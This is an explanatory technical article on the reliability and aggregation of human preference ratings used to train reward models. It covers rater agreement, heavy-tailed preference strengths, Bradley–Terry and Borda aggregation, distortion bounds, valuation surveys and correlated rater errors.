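Zhang and colleagues restored the discarded HelpSteer2 ratings, subtracted each rater's score for one response from their score for the other, and found a kappa of only 0.389 for these differences. Agreement was also low in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), where five raters labeled each conversation turn. The average kappa was 0.33, and all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

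### How reliable is the mean of three ratings?

The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between responses, with the rest coming from rater disagreement. The *Poolwise* figure of 0.62 for a single HelpSteer2 helpfulness rating comes from comparing one rater with the others. Averaging $n$ independent ratings divides the variance from disagreement by $n$. If the reliability of one rating is $\rho$, the reliability of the mean is

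$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With a single-rating reliability of $\rho = 0.62$ and three raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of $1.86/2.24 = 0.83$ for the averaged ratings. Disagreement then accounts for 17% of the variance of the averaged ratings, compared with 38% for single ratings.

For two randomly chosen responses, if scores and errors are roughly normal, the chance that the averages rank them correctly is

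$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{\rho_n}}{\pi}.$$

A single rater puts about 79% of pairs in the same order as a very large panel would, and the average of three raters does so for about 86%. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take six raters.

The estimate of 0.62 depends on the method. *Poolwise* also reports 0.48, calculated from all the raters, and 0.78, calculated from the three kept ratings. These imply reliabilities of 0.73 and 0.91 for the mean of three ratings. The 0.78 estimate is the least convincing because it comes from ratings selected for agreement. It is close to the final kappa of 0.791, as expected because weighted kappa and single-rater reliability measure almost the same thing. For the mean of three unselected ratings, a reliability of 0.73 to 0.83 is more reasonable. None of these figures applies exactly to the released label, which is rounded and comes from selected ratings.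 The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it would count any bias shared by all raters as reliability.

### The shapes of the distributions

The distribution of labels across a dataset can look very different from the distribution of raters' judgements of one item. In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, the general, science and programming labels have two peaks, near −2 and 2. Each label is the average of three similar judgements, so the peaks show that the raters whose judgements were kept usually had a clear preference, not that raters were split over the same pair.

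The multilingual labels have a single peak near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the other raters, may have trained them to give stronger judgements. But Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose labels have a single peak near zero, so this explanation works only if the training changed between the two projects. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, which would make the two responses more similar in quality.

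PRISM scores cluster at 1, 50 and 100. The clusters at 1 and 100 could come from people whose views are more extreme than the scale can record, or from people quickly dragging the slider as far as it goes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a PRISM rater who scored the same stock reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A score of 100 is therefore not good evidence of an extremely strong preference.

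Ratings can also be heavily skewed. Coherence in HelpSteer2 averages 3.64 out of 4, so most responses are near the top of the scale and raters who disagree with the consensus can only score lower. Coherence also had the lowest initial kappa, 0.169. When nearly every response is coherent, even scores paired at random are close, so small disagreements lower kappa considerably, and the low value doesn't mean that raters were especially far apart.

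Only large panels show how ratings of a single item are distributed. In Infinity-Chat, raters split almost evenly across all the options for some response pairs. If ratings of one response were spread evenly over 1 to 5, their standard deviation would be 1.41, and the standard error of the mean would be 0.82 with three raters and 0.28 with 25. In PluriHarms, raters disagreed most about prompts of middling to high harm, such as a question about which objects people most often use to harm themselves. But with 100 raters, even the largest possible disagreement on its slider gives a standard error of only about five points.

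### Why two peaks are not a heavy tail

Suppose a share $p$ of raters belongs to one camp and the rest to another. The two camps' average ratings are $d$ points apart, and the variance within each camp is $w$. The overall variance is

$$w + p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

If 60% of raters score a response around 4 on a 1-to-5 scale and 40% score it around 1, with a variance of 0.25 within each group, the overall variance is $0.25 + 0.24 \times 9 = 2.41$. This is nearly ten times the variance within a group and large for such a short scale, but still finite.

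An even split between two ratings has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value, while a heavy-tailed distribution such as a cut-off power law can have an excess kurtosis in the thousands. When raters come from two evenly matched camps, their average ratings therefore become roughly normal without a large panel.

As with other graded ratings, a Hill estimate for this shape reflects how the options are numbered and doesn't measure a tail. Suppose half the raters give a response 1 and half give it 5. If the cut-off is 1 and the observations above it are all 5s, the estimated tail index is $1/\log 5$, or 0.62, which would imply an infinite mean. Numbering the same five options from 2 to 6 changes the estimate to $1/\log 3$, or 0.91, while numbering them from 0 to 4 makes the cut-off zero and the estimate undefined. If we use fewer top observations, so that the cut-off is also a 5,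 every log ratio is zero and the estimated index is infinite.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred different responses, and at least one rater had a strong preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in the unfiltered HelpSteer2 data. Raters on both sides had strong preferences in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can fall into several categories, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

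| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
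| Answering versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

In one typical dispute, raters compare two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither preference is obviously a mistake. Raters can also disagree about responses with factual errors, because some miss an error or consider it less serious than others do.

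The percentages are rough. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and three of them then tested them on 50 more. The three agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

### Does filtering remove errors or minority views?

A filter that looks only at disagreement removes both rater errors and differences of taste. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may differ because of subjectivity or individual preference as well as misunderstanding of the task. If about a quarter of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs involve errors, the filter probably discards more differences of taste than mistakes. This isn't certain, because an overlooked error may produce a larger gap between ratings than a dispute over length, which would make the filter more likely to catch it.

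Filtering out outlying ratings can greatly reduce a minority's influence on the label, moving it from the population mean towards the majority's view. Suppose 70% of raters would give a response 4 and 30% would give it 1, so the population mean is 3.1. Keeping the three of five ratings closest to one another produces a label of 4 about 84% of the time and a label of 1 about 16% of the time, for an average label of 3.5. With larger panels and a similar rule, the label would almost always be 4.

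Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer asked raters to do. The HelpSteer2 raters followed detailed guidelines, so discarding a rater who misapplied them makes sense. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 raters in five countries followed their own opinions instead of set criteria. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) trained reward models on this dataset and PRISM. Removing unusual judgements from such data would remove some of the variety that the builders set out to collect.

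Careless raters and raters with a consistent minority view both often disagree with others, so we can't tell them apart by measuring agreement between raters. Asking the same person again is a better test. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They judged that in 25 of these cases, such as the stock greeting, the content gave people no real basis for a preference.

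Excluding inconsistent raters can remove real disagreement along with noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, which Ghafouri and colleagues see as evidence that inconsistency biases the average towards leniency. But a rater who scores almost every prompt near 100 has little room to give similar prompts different scores, so some raters may look consistent because they find most prompts harmful. Filtering on consistency would then favour stricter raters, even if the more lenient ones had judged just as carefully.

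## What happens when heavy-tailed preference strengths are recorded as binary choices?

A binary choice is a two-point rating scale, so each vote counts the same however strongly the rater feels. This makes vote shares reliable even when preference strengths have infinite variance. But votes reveal little about large differences between responses and can favour a response that is worse on average.

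### A choice as a preference strength cut off at zero

Suppose rater $i$ prefers response A to response B with strength $d + e_i$, where $d$ is a difference that all raters share and $e_i$ is personal noise, symmetric around zero. The rater picks A if the total is positive, so the chance of a vote for A is

$$P(e_i > -d) = F(d),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the noise. Economists call this a random-utility model, and $F$ is its link function. Normal noise gives a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, and logistic noise gives the Bradley–Terry model. Cauchy noise gives

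$$F(d) = \frac12 + \frac{\arctan d}{\pi},$$

with $d$ measured in noise widths, a width being half the distance between the quartiles. Ali and Aslam (2020), in *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis*, extend this to Student's t noise, whose tail index equals its number of degrees of freedom.

The noise can come from lasting differences between raters or from inconsistency in each rater's own judgments, and one vote per rater isn't enough to tell which. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves more generally that anonymous binary comparisons, however many are collected, identify the overall direction of preference but not what the disagreement means. If the noise is Cauchy, the individual strengths have no mean, and $d$ is their median.

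### Why vote shares are reliable

A vote counts as 1 or 0, so the limit for bounded scales puts its standard deviation at one half or less. The share of $n$ independent votes therefore has a standard error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt n},$$

whatever the tail index of the noise. That is 22 percentage points for five raters and 5 for 100.

The average of 100 Cauchy-distributed preference strengths is exactly as variable as a single one. If the same 100 people vote instead, a developer who knows the link function can estimate the true difference with a standard error of about 0.16 noise widths, provided the difference is near zero. Discarding the sizes of the preferences improves the estimate because the sizes made the average unstable.

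Training on votes limits the influence of each label in a similar way. Let $\delta$ be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(\delta)$, and its derivative is

$$-\sigma(-\delta),$$

which always lies between $-1$ and 0. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses this property to show that small errors in the scores cause only small errors in the loss. For comparison, suppose a rater names $100 as the value of an improvement and the model predicts $1. The derivative of the squared error is then $-198$, and it would be ten times larger if the rater had named about $1,000. A single vote can never pull on the score difference with a force greater than one.

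The limit applies to the score difference, not to the reward model's parameters. A small change in the parameters can change some scores much more than others, so one label can still have an unusually large effect on the parameters.

### How Bradley–Terry shrinks large differences

The next table shows what a Bradley–Terry model infers from a very large number of votes if the noise is actually Cauchy.

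| True difference, in noise widths | Share of votes for A | Difference in Bradley–Terry scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 1.75 |
| 10 | 96.8% | 3.42 |
| 100 | 99.7% | 5.75 |

The fitted differences are in the right order, but the ratio between those for true differences of 10 and 1 is about 3 instead of 10. For large $d$, the share of votes against A is close to $1/(\pi d)$, so the fitted difference is close to $\log(\pi d)$. More generally, if the noise has tail index $a$, the fitted difference grows like $a\log d$. Normal noise has lighter tails than logistic noise, so Bradley–Terry exaggerates large differences instead.

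This shrinkage matters because reinforcement learning maximizes the average score over many prompts. Improving one answer by 10 noise widths adds as much true value as ten improvements of 1 noise width, but it raises the total fitted score only about as much as three of them. Training would therefore favor four small improvements over the large one.

Large differences are also hard to estimate from votes, even if the developer knows the link function. If the true difference is 10, we expect about three of 100 raters to vote for B. If five do, the Cauchy formula gives an estimate of 6.3, and if only one does, it gives 32. With five raters, all of them choose A about 85% of the time, and a unanimous vote is compatible with any large difference.

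### When the order fails as well

If raters compare every pair of responses equally often and share a link function, Bradley–Terry ranks the responses correctly, because a better response has a higher average win rate. If some pairs are never compared, using the wrong link function can reverse the order even when all raters share an underlying preference.

Take four responses to one prompt, with true values of 0 for C, 4 for M, 8 for B and 10 for A, and Cauchy noise of width 1. Raters compare A with C, M with C and B with M. Their votes give these score differences:

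| Comparison | True difference | Share of votes for the first | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 10 | 96.8% | 3.42 |
| M and C | 4 | 92.2% | 2.47 |
| B and M | 4 | 92.2% | 2.47 |

With C's score set to zero, A gets 3.42 and B gets 4.94. The model ranks B first although A is better by two noise widths. Shrinkage affects one large step more than two medium ones. More votes on the same three pairs don't correct the ranking.

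Comparisons that form a cycle can reveal that a Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit heavy-tailed preferences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can match the vote shares exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle. With Cauchy noise, two utility steps of 1 add up to log odds of 2.20, but a direct comparison across both steps gives 1.75, so no scores can match all three vote shares. The paper is mainly about raters who pay more attention to some comparisons than others. This uneven attention can also make a Bradley–Terry fit reverse the order that careful deliberation would give.

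### Learning the link function from the data

The same mismatch can help an analyst estimate the link function. Suppose A beats B in 75% of votes, and B beats C in 75%. Under any single link function of the kind above, the two gaps are equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C in 90% of votes. If the observed share is 85%, then the link function's value at twice the original gap is 85%. With enough comparisons of this kind, the analyst can trace out the whole curve.

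In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) develops this idea for training language models. The method fits the policy (the model's probability of giving each response) without assuming a link function. It recovers rewards only up to scale, which is enough to find the best policy for a given limit on drift from the starting model. The proofs don't require light-tailed noise, but they do require reward differences to be bounded.

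Kallus tested several versions in a simulation with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons per run. The true link function was the average of two logistic curves, which Kallus moved further and further apart. Direct preference optimization, which assumes a single logistic curve, produced worse policies as the distance grew. The best of the new methods outperformed it at every distance. Both curves have exponential tails, so the simulation shows robustness to a wrong link function but doesn't test power-law tails.

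Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating the link function. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy, collects several comparisons between outputs of the old and new versions, and takes a majority vote. It then moves the policy in the direction of the change if the new version won and in the opposite direction otherwise. The method requires a smooth, increasing link function that is symmetric around zero and has a positive slope there. A Cauchy link meets these conditions. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) takes a third approach, alternating between fitting the scores and fitting an increasing curve to the win rates.

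We could replace the logistic link with a Cauchy one, but some useful guarantees would no longer apply. Han, Tang and Xu (2024), in *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models*, derive confidence intervals for a broad class of models in which the logarithm of each outcome's probability is a strictly concave function of the score difference $d$. A Cauchy link fails this condition because the probability of a vote for the lower-scored response falls only like $1/|d|$. The training loss is then no longer convex, so an optimizer can get stuck in a poor solution.

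There is little direct evidence about which tail index fits real choices. Ali and Aslam tested this on citations among four statistics journals, counting each citation as a vote for the cited journal. Noise with 2, 3 or 4 degrees of freedom fitted best, and the journals ranked in the same order for every value they tried. Four journals are too few to learn much about tails from, and citing a journal is a different task from judging two responses.

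### When the vote and the mean disagree

So far, all raters have shared one underlying difference $d$, with symmetric noise around it. If preference strengths are skewed, most raters can prefer one response even though the mean preference is for the other.

Suppose 90 raters prefer A with a strength of 1 and 10 prefer B with a strength of 20. If everyone votes for the response they prefer, A gets 90% of the votes. But the mean strength is

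$$\frac{90 \times 1 - 10 \times 20}{100} = -1.1,$$

which favours B. Asking a million people from the same population would only confirm the 90%.

Binary votes can hide the mean preference even when raters make random errors. If each rater chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with these strengths, A gets 65.8% of the votes. A population in which everyone prefers A with a strength of about 0.65 would produce the same share. One vote per rater can't distinguish the two populations, although their means are $-1.1$ and 0.65. Halpern and colleagues show that this ambiguity arises for every link function that isn't a straight line.

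This example has only two preference strengths, so it has no heavy tail. With heavy tails, the mean can favour B even when a much larger majority prefers A. Suppose each rater's strength of preference for B is a Pareto variable minus a constant $c$. Most raters then prefer A slightly, and a few prefer B strongly. The mean favours B as long as $c$ is below the Pareto mean. The table gives the largest majority that can prefer A while the mean favours B.

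| Tail index of the strengths | Largest majority that the mean can overrule |
|---|---|
| exponential tail, for comparison | 63% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 81% |
| 1.2 | 88% |
| 1.1 | 93% |
| 1 or below | any majority short of 100% |

In the last row, the mean strength in favour of B is infinite, so B would win on the mean even if 99.9% of raters preferred A. If both tails have an index of 1 or below, the mean may not exist. The vote share still exists in either case, and a majority for A means that the median strength is in favour of A. The median is the more sensible target for preferences this extreme.

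Another advantage of votes is that they don't depend on how each rater converts feelings into numbers, which varied between people when they set punitive damages in dollars. If the ten raters who favour B by 20 feel no more strongly than the others and just use larger numbers, the mean of $-1.1$ is misleading. A conflict between the vote and the mean is therefore a reason to distrust the vote only if the recorded strengths are comparable between raters.

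### The impossibility result

The size of the mean preference can be even harder to recover than its direction. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that no algorithm can always recover the mean reward from binary choices, even with only two raters, two responses and unlimited data. Any algorithm's error can be arbitrarily large, depending on the pair of raters.

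We can see why by fixing A's share of the votes at 60%. Each of the two raters supplies half of the votes and follows a Bradley–Terry model. All the pairs of raters in this table produce the same 60%:

| First rater's strength for A | Second rater's strength for A | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10 | −1.39 | 4.3 |
| 100 | −1.39 | 49.3 |

Once the first rater almost always chooses A, further increases in that rater's preference strength have almost no effect on the votes but raise the mean without limit. With two equally weighted raters, the votes still favor the correct response, but with groups of unequal size they can favor the wrong one, as in the 90-to-10 example.

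The theorem requires raters who differ and preference strengths without a known upper limit. It doesn't require a power law, since it applies even to two raters, who can't have a tail. Tails determine how often extreme strengths occur, and therefore how large the error is likely to be in practice.

### RLHF as a Borda count

With more than two responses, Bradley–Terry training ranks them by average win rate, because the best scores make each response's average predicted win rate equal its average observed one:

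$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma(r_y - r_z) \;=\; \text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \succ z).$$

Here $z$ is a randomly drawn candidate, and the left side increases with $r_y$. Voting theorists call ranking by average win rate the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century.

The Borda winner can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two responses, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so B has the highest Borda score. Yet A would beat either of the others in a majority vote. If a developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority label before training, as is common practice, A comes first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests a response wins.

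The Borda count reflects a little of how strongly people feel. B wins here because 40% of raters put A last, while nobody puts B last. But the result also depends on which candidates are present, since A would win if C were absent. Procaccia and colleagues show that near-duplicate candidates can substantially change the scores, and they propose giving them less weight. None of this depends on tails, because Borda scores are averages of probabilities and so exist for every distribution of preference strengths.

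### How much average utility can votes lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the chosen responses can be, which an impossibility result does not. Its measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average utility to that of the policy learned from votes. A distortion of 2 means that the learned policy may provide only half the achievable average utility.

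They assume that each rater's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that a rater prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(\eta(u_A-u_B))$. A larger $\eta$ means less random choices. If each rater contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

This is 1.08 for $\eta = 1$, 2.5 for $\eta = 5$ and 5.0 for $\eta = 10$.

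The formula comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Small differences in utility move the vote share by about $\eta/4$ per unit, but a difference of one unit moves it by only $\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12$, which is always less than one half. The ratio of these two numbers is the distortion limit, which measures how much votes overcount small preferences relative to large ones. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that raters whose choices are perfectly consistent with their utilities reveal nothing about the intensity of their preferences.

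Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It trains a policy to produce responses that no other policy's responses would beat on average, without compressing the votes into a single score per response. Standard RLHF does worse. When the policy can drift freely from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at least about $\eta$ and at most of order $\eta^2$. When drift is restricted, Gölz and colleagues found cases in which distortion grows exponentially with $\eta$, and cases in which it is unbounded when the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently.

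In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, who co-wrote both papers, assessed RLHF more favourably. They traced the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses that raters compared and those that the starting model tends to produce. For a version of RLHF that clips the rewards, the distortion in a representative case is of order $\eta B$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $B$ limits how far the log-probabilities of responses can differ between the two distributions. If raters compare responses drawn from the starting model itself, the distortion is of order $\eta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

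This makes RLHF a reasonable method when its training comparisons match the model, but it doesn't remove the basic limit. It is best to collect comparisons of the model's own responses, and to collect new ones if the model changes a lot before training.

All these bounds concern differences between raters, and they assume utilities between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy-tailed preference strengths. Gölz and colleagues need some limit on utilities to keep distortion finite. If utilities ranged from 0 to $R$ with the same noise, rescaling them would replace $\eta$ with $\eta R$ in the formula. The guarantee therefore weakens in proportion to the largest possible utility and disappears if utilities have no upper limit.

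The worst case may also be far from typical. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one vote per respondent for training, and measured utility with held-out ratings. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in its worst-served group. A method that took group membership into account reduced this to 1.08. Their theory also shows that distortion approaches 1 when the members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to choose.

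### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer one option with strength 1 and 30% prefer the other with strength $M$. Standard RLHF chooses the majority's option however large $M$ is, although the other has the higher mean utility once $M$ is above 2.33. If preferences are symmetric, a different loss can recover the order of the mean utilities.

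They then analyse how RLHF combines raters who weigh the features of a response differently. If feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted direction is a weighted average of the raters' own directions that gives less weight to raters whose choices are more predictable. A rater with very strong preferences therefore gets very little weight.

Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that RLHF caps the influence of strong preferences, much as an ordinary vote does, but doesn't erase it. They conclude that RLHF ignores raters with very strong preferences in the limit. But a rater's weight falls in inverse proportion to preference strength, so the rater's contribution, which is weight times strength, levels off at a positive constant. For normally distributed differences with a standard deviation of 1, a rater with strength 10 contributes about 0.39, compared with 0.21 for a rater with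 strength 1.

The sign estimator replaces the logarithmic loss with a count of correct predictions, so it chooses scores that agree with as many votes as possible, regardless of the margin. If individual preferences are distributed symmetrically around the mean, a majority prefers A exactly when the mean preference favours A, so following the majority on every pair gives the right order. The argument relies on symmetry and an increasing link function, so it also works for Cauchy-distributed preferences, with the centre of the distribution in place of the missing mean. It fails for the 90-to-10 population, which isn't symmetric.

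In the linear model that Aouad and colleagues study, the error of the sign estimator shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many votes. Averaging amounts with a tail index of 1.5 gives the same rate, but here the cause is the all-or-nothing loss rather than the tails. In simulations with language-model personas based on real people, the estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of comparisons to 8%. These simulations didn't assume symmetry, which suggests that the method still works under moderate asymmetry.

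### What more information per rater can reveal

Several votes from the same person reveal more than the same number from different people. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater in a population. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task, which reveal that user's win probability. Such data are scarce, and one collection from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

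Heavy-tailed noise can make it easier to infer preference strength from repeated binary choices, if the noise comes from a rater's own wavering. Under Bradley–Terry noise, a rater with a preference strength of 10 votes against that preference about once in 22,000 comparisons, so no realistic number of repeats could distinguish a strength of 10 from one of 20. Under Cauchy noise, the rater does so about once in 32 comparisons at a strength of 10 and once in 63 at a strength of 20, so a few hundred repeats would begin to separate the two. In practice, though, people may remember and repeat their earlier answer.

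*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time a rater takes to choose as a second source of information. In its model, raters decide faster when their preferences are stronger, and combining response times with choices gives a consistent estimate of the population's average preference. This depends on the model being right, and a rater might also answer quickly out of carelessness.

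### Yes-or-no valuation surveys

Environmental economists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a public benefit, such as protecting a species, and ask whether the respondent would vote for it at a stated cost, called a bid. Different respondents see different bids. The share who say yes at a bid of $b$ estimates the chance that willingness to pay, $W$, exceeds $b$, and the mean is the area under this curve:

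$$E[W] = \int_0^\infty P(W > b)\,db .$$

Each answer is binary, so every share on the curve has a bounded standard error. The mean still depends on the tail, including the part beyond the highest bid.

*Fat Tails and Truncated Bids in Contingent Valuation* (Parsons and Myers, 2016) reports a survey of 1,382 people in New Jersey and Delaware who were asked whether they would pay a given amount, or bid, to protect the red knot, a migratory shorebird. The bids ranged from $25 to $10,000, and 23% of those asked about $10,000 said yes. Estimated mean willingness to pay was $102 per household when the analysis included bids up to $200, $533 with bids up to $2,000, and $2,254 with all bids. The median was $89 in each case. The highest bid included accounted for 69% to 91% of the mean, depending on the analysis.

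These estimates don't assume a particular curve, and they count each person at the lowest value consistent with their answers, so choosing the wrong formula didn't cause the problem. The problem is also common. In about 60% of the 86 valuation studies that Parsons and Myers reviewed, at least 20% of respondents said yes to the highest bid in at least one scenario.

Fitting a curve extends the tail beyond the highest bid by assumption. The log-logistic curve is

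$$P(W > b) = \frac{1}{1+(b/M)^a},$$

where $M$ is the median and $a$ is the shape parameter. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which the logarithms of $M$ and $b$ replace the two scores, multiplied by $a$. For large bids it falls like $b^{-a}$, so $a$ is also the tail index. The mean is

$$M\,\frac{\pi/a}{\sin(\pi/a)} \quad \text{if } a > 1,$$

and infinite if $a$ is 1 or less. It is 1.6 times the median for a shape of 2, 5.2 times for 1.2 and 10 times for 1.1. A small change in the fitted shape can therefore produce a very different mean from almost the same answers.

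Kerr likewise found in *Dichotomous choice contingent valuation probability distributions* that the choice of distribution hardly affects the median but makes estimates of the mean vary widely. Cutting off the curve keeps the mean finite, but Ready and Hu explain in *Statistical approaches to the fat tail problem for dichotomous choice contingent valuation* that the result is only a lower bound on the true mean.

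An ordinary comparison of two AI responses provides less information than a valuation survey. It reveals only whether a rater's preference strength is positive, like a survey that asks everyone about a single bid of zero. Valuation surveys show part of the tail, but even they often can't determine the mean.

The red knot survey also shows that an apparent heavy tail may not reflect real preferences. Between 30% and 40% of people said yes at bids from $200 to $500, and 23% did at $10,000. A power law through the yes rates at $200 and $10,000 would have a tail index of about 0.1. Parsons and Myers don't believe so many households would really pay $10,000 for one species of bird. They attribute the tail to people who didn't treat the cost as real, for example because they voted yes just to support the cause.

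Careless answers distort a mean much more than a vote. Suppose 20% of respondents answer at random. In a valuation survey, they add 10 percentage points to the yes rate at every bid, which adds $20 to the mean if the highest bid is $200 and $1,000 if it is $10,000. If raters comparing two responses would otherwise split 75% to 25%, random answers from 20% of them change the split to 70% to 30%. The better response still wins, but the Bradley–Terry difference falls from 1.10 to 0.85.

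## Are raters independent, and are they judging the same thing?

The limit theorems assume that judgements are independent and come from one distribution. Bounded ratings have finite variance, but they can still violate both assumptions. If raters share errors, their average is less precise than the square-root rule implies. If raters answer different questions, the average may be precise but hard to interpret.

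### Why correlated raters stop helping

Suppose $n$ raters judge the same response. Each rater's error has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two raters have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the total error contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum e_i\Big) = n s^2 + n(n-1)\rho s^2 .$$

Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = s^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right].$$

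More raters shrink only the second term, so the variance never falls below $\rho s^2$. Since $n$ independent raters would give a variance of $s^2/n$, the effective number of raters is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

which approaches $1/\rho$ as the panel grows. With a correlation of 0.2, five raters count as 2.8, and no number of raters counts as more than five.

| Correlation of errors | 3 raters | 5 raters | 25 raters | 100 raters | Upper limit |
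|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, turns the formula around. To match $n_0$ independent raters, a developer needs

$$\frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1-n_0\rho}$$

correlated ones. With a correlation of 0.2, it takes six raters to match three independent ones and 16 to match four. Matching five is impossible.

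The spread of the ratings doesn't reveal a shared error, because such an error moves them all together. With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the usual error bar would be about $0.09s$, while the true standard error is $0.46s$.

The correlation that matters is between raters' errors, not between their ratings. Two raters who both give good responses high scores have correlated ratings, which is desirable and is what HelpSteer2's reliability of 0.62 measures. An error is a rating's deviation from the target, meaning whatever the developer wants to know, so whether errors are correlated depends on the target. If the target is the average opinion in a pool and the developer picks raters from it at random, their errors are independent, because any bias the whole pool shares is part of the average. If the target is the opinion of the model's users or of a careful expert, that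 bias is an error all the raters share.

### Where shared errors come from

Raters who follow the same guidelines will share any mistake in them. For example, a guideline that overvalues detail raises every rater's score for a long answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that raters for Community Alignment were told to rely only on their own opinions, which reduced this risk. But raters' own opinions can also share a bias.

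Raters' preference for longer responses is a well-studied example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a test in which a language model chose between responses using a principle that favours length. Its choices matched 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, and 57.7% of those in PRISM. Guessing would match about 50%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed data in which preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that raters tended to prefer the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when the difference was very large.

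These effects are small. Suppose two responses are equally good and every rater picks the longer one 57% of the time. The shared error in the vote share is 7 percentage points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.02 between raters' errors. Random error is 22 points with five raters and falls to 7 only with about 50. Some of the preference for length may be justified, because a longer answer can be more complete.

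A small error that raters share matters more in training than in a single panel, because a reward model learns from thousands of pairs. Random errors largely cancel across those pairs, but a consistent preference for length doesn't. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the data, and that raters reward responses that agree with a user's beliefs.

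Lee looked for correlation between votes on the same prompt in Chatbot Arena and found that accounting for it changed the standard errors by less than 0.1% for nearly all pairs of models. This is only slightly reassuring because prompts there rarely repeat, so there was little correlation to find. Lee also didn't group votes by rater or look for biases that all raters share.

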